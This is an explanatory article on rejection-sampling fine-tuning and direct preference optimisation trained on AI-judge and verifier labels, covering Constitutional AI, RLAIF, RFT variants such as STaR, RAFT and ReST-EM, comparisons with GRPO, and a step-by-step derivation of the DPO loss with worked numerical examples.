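# Rejection-Sampling Fine-Tuning and Direct Preference Optimisation on AI-Labelled Data

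## From AI labels to a trained model

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways to improve a language model with labels that mark some answers as better than others. Developers use them in post-training, the stages that turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. RFT keeps the best answers and trains the model to imitate them. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Both are simpler than reinforcement learning, the older approach, in which the model produces new answers and receives rewards for them throughout training. The labels used to come mainly from people, but another language model or a program that checks correctness now supplies a large share of them.

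### Completions and their probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A completion is one whole answer that the model produces for a prompt, token by token. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

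$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the completion and $\pi$ is the model. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation (here, the prompt) to a probability distribution over actions (here, completions). A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 give 0.1. Real completions run to hundreds of tokens, and 200 tokens at 0.7 each give about $10^{-31}$. Researchers therefore use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability is about −2.3 for the short completion and −71 for the long one. Long completions get low values regardless of quality, and a training run can double the probability of a particular long answer while leaving it extremely unlikely.

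Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of completions that somebody has picked out as worth imitating. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the completion, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make each token of the completion more likely given the tokens before it. The loss is the same as in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. Unlike in pretraining, developers mask the prompt, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. They also cut the learning rate, which governs the size of each step, by one or two orders of magnitude. The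 learning rate for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from a peak of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining to $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in fine-tuning.

Nothing in this loss marks a completion as bad. SFT trains the model to imitate every completion in its dataset, so the developer has to apply any judgement of quality earlier, when deciding what goes into the dataset.

### Where the labels come from

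Training on AI labels usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. The developer assembles prompts, samples several completions for each, obtains labels for them, and trains the model. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different completions. RFT and DPO can share every step before training. DPO also needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model that is used to measure how much the trained model has changed. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese family of open models, describes using the SFT model as the reference.

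The whole procedure can take very little data and compute. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a study of the stilted style of machine-written text, sampled eight completions for each of 32 prompts from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A judge model compared pairs of completions twice, and DPO then trained the model on 89 of the pairs where the two verdicts agreed. Training took four and a half minutes of GPU time. In a blind evaluation, the new model won 18 of 24 comparisons and lost two, but 24 comparisons are too few to prove much about quality.

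An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares completions by a written rubric or set of principles. In a comparison, the judge picks the better of two completions. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used the probabilities that the judge assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" to get a graded preference. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges tend to favour one position. A judge can also rate completions one at a time. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) did this for the preference data behind its Swiss open models, using a scale from one to five and taking the expected value over the five rating tokens. A judge that puts 80% on "5" and 20% on "4" gives a score of 4.8.

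A verifier is an automatic check of correctness that returns a pass or a fail. In the same project, the verifier for mathematics compares the final answer with a known solution, the one for code runs the program and passes it only if it succeeds on every test, and others check formal constraints, such as formatting instructions. Verifier labels don't depend on a judge's tastes, but verifiers exist only where a program can check correctness, and they give an elegant proof and a barely readable one the same label if both are correct. Xu and colleagues used verifiers for the reinforcement-learning stage and judges for DPO. This division is common, but RFT and DPO can each use either kind of label.

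Suppose the prompt is "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" The model produces four completions, and a judge scores them 4.8, 4.1, 2.9 and 1.2. The first explains clearly that green chlorophyll breaks down and reveals yellow pigments that were already in the leaf. The second gives the same explanation at twice the length. The third says only that trees respond to the season, and the fourth attributes the colour to frost.

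### From Constitutional AI to open pipelines

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a model applied them. In the first stage, a helpful model answered prompts that people or other models had written to elicit harmful content. It then criticised its own answer using one of the principles and revised it. The researchers then ran SFT on the revisions.

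In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model received them as options (A) and (B) together with one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The label was the feedback model's normalised probabilities for the two options, so a 70/30 split stayed 70/30. These soft labels gave much better results than rounding to 0 or 1. The feedback model labelled 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers trained a preference model on both sets to predict which answer will be preferred, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), by analogy with the established reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

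Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models to compare AI labels directly with human ones on the same task, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to the SFT baseline 71% of the time on summaries, against 73% for the RLHF model. On helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On harmlessness the AI labels did better, with 88% of answers rated harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. When the AI judge was no larger than the policy, evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. These results cover three fairly subjective tasks and a small policy, so they do not establish how well AI labels work in mathematics or law.

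Low cost helped spread the practice at least as much as such results did. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper than human annotation. Lambert now estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a strong bias, so their mistakes repeat in one direction.

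Both of these early systems still needed a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed both by training directly on the preference pairs. In the paper's outline, people label the pairs, but the loss depends only on which completion was preferred, so a judge model can label them instead without any change to the method.

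Open recipes soon settled into a sequence of stages. *Tulu 3* (2024), again from the Allen Institute, uses SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with a verifier's rewards. Its preference data compare completions from the SFT model with those of other models. The institute's successor recipe, for OLMo 3, uses about 260,000 pairs for DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks these down by origin. For 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected completions from the output of 23 open models. Another 125,000 were made without a judge, by treating a strong model's completion as preferred over a weak model's. The last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

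Xu and colleagues kept the prompts from the OLMo 3 preference data but discarded the answers and labels. They generated new completions with 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, and had a large Qwen model score them. They then paired the highest-scoring completion for each prompt with the lowest. For their smaller model, they generated and scored completions during training instead of using this fixed dataset. The policy wrote 12 new completions per prompt, and a judge scored them.

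### Preferences, distance and the penalty

Turning comparisons into a training signal takes a model of how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that one item beats another at its share of their combined strength, so that strengths of 3 and 1 imply a win three times in four. With strengths written as exponentials of a reward $r$, the formula becomes

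$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the four scores for the autumn leaves were rewards of this kind, the first completion would beat the second with probability $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.67$ and the last with probability $\sigma(3.6) \approx 0.97$. Adding ten to all four would change nothing, since only differences count. A judge's five-point scale has no particular reason to match the scale of $r$, however, and in practice researchers fit $r$ to the observed choices. The model also assumes that one number per completion explains every choice, which rules out a judge that consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

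A reward alone would invite the policy to drift anywhere that scores well. To hold it back, researchers measure its distance from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over completions that the policy produces. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the four completions were the only possible ones and the reference model gave each a probability of 25%, a policy that gave them 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% would have a divergence of 0.28 nats, and one that always produced the first would have a divergence of 1.39 nats. A real model has too many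 possible completions to sum over, so practitioners estimate the divergence by sampling from the policy and averaging the difference in log-probability.

Reward and distance meet in a single objective, which RLHF systems maximise directly and from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

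The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it learned, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Taking the judge's scores as rewards, the objective for the toy policies comes out as follows:

| Policy (probabilities of the four completions) | Expected score | KL in nats | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 5 |
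|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (25, 25, 25, 25%) | 3.25 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Moderate shift (55, 25, 15, 5%) | 4.16 | 0.28 | 4.13 | 3.88 | 2.78 |
| Always the first (100, 0, 0, 0%) | 4.80 | 1.39 | 4.66 | 3.41 | −2.13 |

Of the three options, always producing the top answer is best at β = 0.1, the moderate shift is best at β = 1, and leaving the model unchanged is best at β = 5. Plain RFT has no such coefficient. It runs SFT on the selected completions, using a loss that does not include the reference model.

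### What each method takes from the four completions

In its simplest version, RFT trains only on the completion that scored 4.8 and drops the rest, including the answer that scored 4.1 and was nearly as good. The model gets no signal that blaming the frost was a mistake. RFT also uses the score only for selection, so it would train in the same way on a completion that won with 2.0 because the others were even worse, unless the developer also sets a minimum score.

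With the pairing that Xu and colleagues use, DPO takes the completion that scored 4.8 as chosen and the one that scored 1.2 as rejected. It therefore keeps an example of failure, which RFT discards. The two middle completions go unused, although four completions could form six pairs. The standard loss uses only the order of the two scores, so it would be the same if they had been 3.1 and 3.0. It also doesn't account for whether the chosen completion was good in absolute terms.

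A verifier changes which data each method can use. If all four completions pass, RFT can train on all of them, but DPO has no preference pair. If all four fail, neither method can use the prompt.

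## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

RFT trains a model on its own completions. In each round, the developer samples N completions per prompt, scores them, selects some, removes duplicates and runs SFT on what is left. The trained model can then generate the completions for another round. Published versions differ mostly in how they select completions and which model they start fine-tuning from in each round.

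### One round in detail

The N completions sampled for a prompt need to vary, because identical ones leave nothing to choose between. Developers control the variety with the temperature, T. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, and the sampling program divides these scores by T before converting them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1, they have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 0.7, and 0.74 and 0.26 at T = 1.3. A higher temperature produces more of the rarer solutions, but also more mistakes.

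Yuan et al. (2023) named RFT in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They used SFT to train a model on human-written solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with known answers, then sampled 100 completions per question at T = 0.7. A program discarded every completion with a wrong final answer or a wrong intermediate calculation. For LLaMA-7B, about 53 of the 100 remained. Many of these were rewordings of the same solution, so the researchers kept only one completion for each distinct list of equations, which left about five per question. They added these to the human-written solutions and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set. Test accuracy rose from 35.9% with the human solutions alone to 41.7%.

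The number of distinct solutions mattered more than the number of completions. Training without deduplication, on roughly ten times as many sampled completions, took much longer and gave similar accuracy. A 33-billion-parameter model passed the check more often, 89% of the time, but produced only 2.8 distinct solutions per question, and RFT did not improve it. Training LLaMA-7B on the pooled solutions of several models raised its accuracy to 49.3%.

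### Passing a check and ranking first

A verifier passes or fails each completion, and the developer keeps every one that passes, which may be all N or none. A judge or reward model gives graded scores, so the developer usually applies best-of-N, which keeps the top-scoring completion for each prompt. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used this rule with a reward model and called the method reward-ranked fine-tuning.

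Dong and colleagues rank completions within each prompt because a reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so a score of 3 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 3 on another. Ranking also makes the scale of the scores irrelevant. The researchers include an optional penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before ranking, the developer subtracts β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's from each score. A completion that the starting model was very unlikely to write then needs a higher score to win.

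The alternative is to select from the whole pool. In ReST (Gulcehre and colleagues, 2023), the developer keeps every completion that scores above a threshold and raises the threshold over successive rounds of fine-tuning. Suppose the completions for the question about autumn leaves score 4.8, 4.1, 2.9 and 1.2, and those for a harder question score 3.0, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.5. Best-of-four keeps the 4.8 and the 3.0. A threshold of 4 keeps the 4.8 and the 4.1 and takes nothing from the harder question. Pool-wide selection avoids training the model on mediocre answers, but it shifts the training data towards prompts that the model already handles well. With pass/fail labels, changing the threshold has no effect, since any value between 0 and 1 selects the same completions.

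### From STaR to ReST-EM

The loop is older than the name RFT. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applied it to reasoning problems. The model wrote its reasoning for each problem, and the researchers added the solutions that reached the right answer to the training set. When the model failed, they gave it the correct answer and asked it to write reasoning that led there, a step they called rationalisation. They fine-tuned on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

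In April 2023, Dong and colleagues applied best-of-N selection by a reward model to both language models and image generators. In July, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) described using the same selection rule to train a large chat model, followed by a stage of reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues published their version in August. In December, *Beyond Human Data* by Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) presented ReST-EM, a simplified form of ReST tested on Google's PaLM 2 models with competition mathematics (the MATH dataset) and programming exercises (APPS).

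| Method | Completions per prompt | What goes into SFT | Model at the start of each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, always taking the most probable token | Correct solutions and rationalised ones | Original pretrained model |
| RAFT | Several, sampled | The highest-scoring one | Current policy |
| Llama 2 | Several, sampled | The highest-scoring one, later also the best from earlier rounds | Base model |
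| RFT (Yuan and colleagues) | 100 at T = 0.7 | All correct ones with distinct equations, plus human solutions | Pretrained model, one round only |
| ReST-EM | 32 (mathematics) or 64 (code) at T = 0.7 | Up to 10 correct ones | Original pretrained model |

### The gradient

Singh and colleagues derive the loop from expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first step reweights the old policy's distribution by the reward:

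$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

If $r$ is 1 for a correct completion and 0 for an incorrect one, $q$ is the old policy restricted to correct completions and rescaled to sum to one. The developer can draw from $q$ by sampling from the old policy and discarding the failures, which is rejection sampling in the statistical sense. The second step fits a new policy to $q$ by SFT on the kept completions. When both steps are exact, each round either raises a lower bound on the log-probability of success or leaves it unchanged. Real training uses a finite sample and an imperfect fit, so this guarantee is only approximate, and it applies only to the training prompts.

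The same procedure is also a simple form of policy gradient, the family of methods to which most reinforcement learning for language models belongs. A policy-gradient method changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

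RFT raises the log-probability of the kept completions, which is the same as weighting every sampled completion by a reward of 1 or 0:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{RFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The two expressions agree at the first training step, when $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model, but diverge as training continues on the old samples. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this divergence in a variant called RAFT++, which weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. RAFT++ also clips the ratio so that a single token cannot dominate an update.

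In either form, a discarded completion has weight zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Its probability may still fall, but only because training raises the probability of the kept completions and probabilities must sum to one.

Most reinforcement-learning methods subtract a baseline from the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), an online method that became popular after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1, samples a group of completions for each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each completion's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 completions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct completion gets a weight of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58, whereas RFT would give them weights of 1 and 0. If all 16 are correct, GRPO gives them all zero weight and the prompt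 doesn't contribute to the update, while RFT trains on all 16 with full weight.

In theory, a constant baseline reduces noise in the gradient without changing its expected value over fresh samples. But a developer who trains for several epochs on one finite set of completions is far from this ideal case, so it can matter whether a completion gets a weight of zero or a negative weight.

### Easy prompts and hard prompts

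Because RFT has no baseline, each prompt influences training in proportion to the number of completions that pass. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct completion among $N$ is $1-(1-p)^N$, and the expected number of correct completions is $Np$. The last column of the table shows the effect of keeping at most four correct completions per prompt.

| Success rate on the prompt | Chance of at least one correct in 16 | Expected number correct | Expected number kept, cap of 4 |
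|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.99 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 14.4 | 4.0 |

A prompt that the model solves 90% of the time contributes 18 times as many completions as one that it solves 5% of the time, although the model has far less left to learn from the easier prompt. The cap of four reduces the ratio to five. A cap of one would reduce it to 1.8 rather than 1, because the harder prompt still yields no correct completions 44% of the time, but it would also discard the alternative solutions that helped Yuan and colleagues' models. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 completions out of 32 or 64.

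A larger N helps with the hard prompts but takes much more compute. A 95% chance of at least one correct completion requires 59 samples at a success rate of 5% and 299 at 1%. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 samples for each of 100 prompts, about a third of them hard, and did not use a cap. The hard prompts supplied 595 of the 7,961 kept completions, or 7%, and five prompts had no correct completion.

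### Settings

The best sampling temperature depends on the model and changes during training. Yuan and colleagues found that raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 for their 33-billion-parameter model increased the number of distinct solutions per question from 2.8 to 4.8, while the number of correct completions fell only from 89 to 82. For a *Llama 2* chat model that had gone through rounds of preference training, the highest rewards among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. Meta's researchers concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

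Learning rates vary with the setting. Xiong and colleagues, who updated the policy over many short iterations, used $10^{-6}$. Chaudhry trained with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, and tried $10^{-5}$, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ with two, four and eight epochs. Validation accuracy ranged from 57% to 67%, and the two lowest scores came from the highest learning rate with the most epochs. With 100 validation problems the standard error is nearly five points, so the sweep gives little reason to prefer one moderate setting over another. A missing end-of-completion token, which is easy to overlook, had a clearer effect. The first version of the training code left it out, and up to 36% of validation completions then ran on until they hit the length limit.

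A developer who runs several rounds must also decide whether to train the current policy further or start again from the base model with the new data. Singh and colleagues compared the two on programming and found similar accuracy on APPS, but the model that restarted from the base did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training set. Restarting keeps the policy from drifting further with each round, but it does not prevent forgetting by itself. The Llama 2 models restarted from the base every time, and the third version, trained only on samples from the second, still became worse at rhyming poems. Meta's researchers report that adding the best completions from all earlier rounds solved the problem, but they do not give figures.

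The best number of rounds seems to depend on the number of prompts. On MATH, with 7,500 training problems, PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%, so sampling again after each round helped slightly more than taking more samples at once. On APPS, with 2,342 problems, most of the gain came in the first round. Test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

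### Wrong reasoning, lost diversity and unsolved prompts

A check on the final answer accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *STaR* reports many poor rationales on tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes/no questions. Suppose a model reasons its way to the answer 20% of the time and otherwise guesses between two options. Of 16 completions, on average 3.2 are correct through sound reasoning and 6.4 through lucky guesses, so two thirds of the completions kept for training contain bad reasoning. Rationalisation carries a similar risk, because the model is given the correct answer before it writes the reasoning. Singh and colleagues dropped it after preliminary experiments in which it produced substantially more solutions with the right answer and the wrong reasoning. Yuan and colleagues check every intermediate calculation, which catches some of these cases but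 cannot detect a calculation that is correct but irrelevant.

The policy can also lose diversity. Xiong and colleagues tracked its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, and found that entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but it slowed markedly after about 100 iterations and ended slightly behind GRPO. They attribute the slowdown to training only on correct completions, which reduces entropy, because a policy with low entropy rarely finds new lines of reasoning. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 for a small Llama model, its entropy fell less and its later progress slowed less, which supports the link between the two.

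Short runs lose less diversity. After a few rounds of ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L was more likely than the base model to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, for every k that Singh and colleagues tested. A majority vote over 64 answers also improved, from 44.0% to 48.8%. A policy that had lost its diversity would have gained little from more attempts. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model solved 98 of 100 problems within 64 attempts, and the single-round RFT models solved 94 to 96. Diversity loss therefore looks like a danger mainly for long runs that repeatedly train a model on its own output.

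The EM formula helps to explain why. An exact update would preserve the relative probabilities of any two correct completions, since both have a reward of 1. But with 16 samples, a correct solution with a probability of 1% is missing from the training data 85% of the time, and it can be missed again in each further round. Best-of-N selection is stricter, because a good answer that always ranks second never enters the data.

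However, training only on correct completions may not be the whole cause. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, studied an idealised model in which common lines of reasoning solve most instances of a task and rare ones solve the hard remainder. They proved that RAFT drives the rare lines towards zero probability, as do several reinforcement-learning methods that use negative signals, including GRPO without a KL penalty. Rejecting easy prompts or adding a KL penalty helps preserve the rare lines. They caution that the proof does not apply directly to large models.

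The third failure is that prompts the model never solves provide no training signal. With a verifier, RFT can make occasional successes more frequent, but it needs some successes to start with. STaR reports that the loop failed to get going with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even on arithmetic. Best-of-N selection by a judge does produce training data for these prompts, but the selected response may be only the least bad of N failures.

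### RFT against GRPO

If discarded completions contain useful information, a method that learns from them should do better than RFT. Xiong and colleagues tested this on a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, they took 1,024 prompts and sampled four completions for each from the current policy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 23.6% before training, 52.3% after plain RAFT, 56.1% after RAFT++ and 56.3% after GRPO. A Llama model with three billion parameters scored 25.9%, 27.6% and 28.4% after the same three methods. On the Qwen model, RAFT++'s correction for stale samples therefore added nearly four points, while GRPO, which also learns from failures, scored only 0.2 points higher than RAFT++.

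Their further experiments suggest that training on failures can also do harm. Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method that here gave correct completions a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, reached only 24.2% on the Llama model, less than plain RAFT. Its training reward improved most when the researchers removed prompts on which all completions had failed. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, added little. RFT and GRPO both skip such prompts automatically, which may be one reason their results were so close.

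Chaudhry's October 2026 experiment reached a different result with far less data. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and give a single number, which a program can check exactly. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one of three prompt sets: 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, or the 73 mixed-difficulty prompts whose eight trial completions included both successes and failures. Each combination of method and prompt set ran with three random seeds. On the first two sets, RFT and GRPO each used 19,200 completions. RFT drew all its completions from the base model before training, whereas GRPO sampled from the current policy at each of its 300 steps. RFT's settings were tuned in a 27-run search, while GRPO used a single published recipe. The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, of which the base model solved 67.3%.

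| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Curated (73 prompts) | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

Chaudhry preregistered only the comparison on the curated set, where GRPO also had more completions to learn from (19,200 against 14,016). GRPO's lead was similar on the other two sets, so the extra completions are unlikely to explain it. GRPO models wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often, but they stayed at least six points ahead on the test problems even when every truncated RFT answer was counted as correct and every truncated GRPO answer as wrong. On a set of harder problems outside the training range, too many answers were truncated to draw a conclusion.

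A single round of RFT hardly improved on the untrained model. On the hardest third of the test problems, the RFT models scored between 23% and 30%, compared with 29% before training, while the GRPO models scored between 41% and 58%. GRPO's lead is therefore largely its own gain over the starting point, and the result is better evidence about this form of RFT than about training on correct completions in general.

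Sample freshness accounts for part of the disagreement with Xiong and colleagues, whose RAFT sampled from the current policy in every iteration. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, sampling from the latest policy each time, accuracy rose to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. That gain is uncertain, because evaluating the same model on a different machine could shift its score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining gap may come from GRPO's use of failed completions, its comparison of completions within each group, its fresher samples (it drew new ones 300 times, compared with three for iterated RFT), its higher learning rate or its additional completions. The experiment does not separate these causes or show how much a cap per prompt would have helped. Chaudhry thinks a cap might narrow the gap, since GRPO gained most on hard problems, which made up only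 a small part of RFT's training data.

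## How direct preference optimisation works

DPO trains the policy to raise the probability of the chosen completion relative to the rejected one, whereas RFT gives discarded completions no weight in the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the KL-penalised objective that RLHF systems maximise. They rearranged that objective's exact solution so that the policy itself takes the place of the reward model.

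### From the objective to the loss

The KL divergence, like the expected reward, is an average over the policy's own completions, so both parts of the objective fit into one expectation. For a single prompt, with $x$ left out of the notation from here on, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, everything then fits inside one logarithm:

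$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, fixes that and gives a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

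The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$. The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimal policy is therefore π\*, which is the reference model with each completion's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. Lambert's *Lecture 6* sets out the same algebra line by line.

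The table shows the effect for the four completions about autumn leaves. It again uses the judge's scores as rewards, with a reference probability of 25% for each completion and β = 1.

| Reward | exp(reward) | Reference probability | Optimal probability | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 121.5 | 25% | 59.8% | 0.87 |
| 4.1 | 60.3 | 25% | 29.7% | 0.17 |
| 2.9 | 18.2 | 25% | 8.9% | −1.03 |
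| 1.2 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.6% | −2.73 |

Here Z is 50.8, a quarter of the second column's total. The optimal policy reaches an objective of β log Z = 3.93, slightly higher than the 3.88 for the moderate shift earlier. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy would produce the first completion 99.9% of the time, and at β = 5 only 33% of the time.

For a real model, Z is a sum over every possible completion, which nobody can compute. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

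$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both contain the same term β log Z, so it cancels. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen completion and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the preference probability is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

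The first and last completions in the table differ by 0.87 + 2.73 = 3.6. This gives a preference probability of 0.97, the same as with the original scores.

The final step replaces the unknown π\* with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood. In other words, training adjusts the policy until the formula assigns a high probability to the preferences in the dataset. With the margin Δ defined as the chosen completion's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the loss for one pair is

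$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}$$

A conventional reward model trains on the same loss, with its own scores in place of β times the log-ratios. The DPO loss requires only four log-probabilities per preference pair, one from each model for each completion, and no new sampling. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its two log-probabilities before training starts. Lambert estimates in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this halves peak memory use.

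### What a training step does

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). The reference model is frozen, so its terms vanish from the derivative of Δ, and the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r)\right]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The first term in the brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen completion, as SFT would, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The factor βσ(−βΔ) in front scales both terms. σ(−βΔ) is the probability that the formula currently gives to the wrong order, so the weight is close to β for a pair that the policy gets badly wrong and close to zero for one it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

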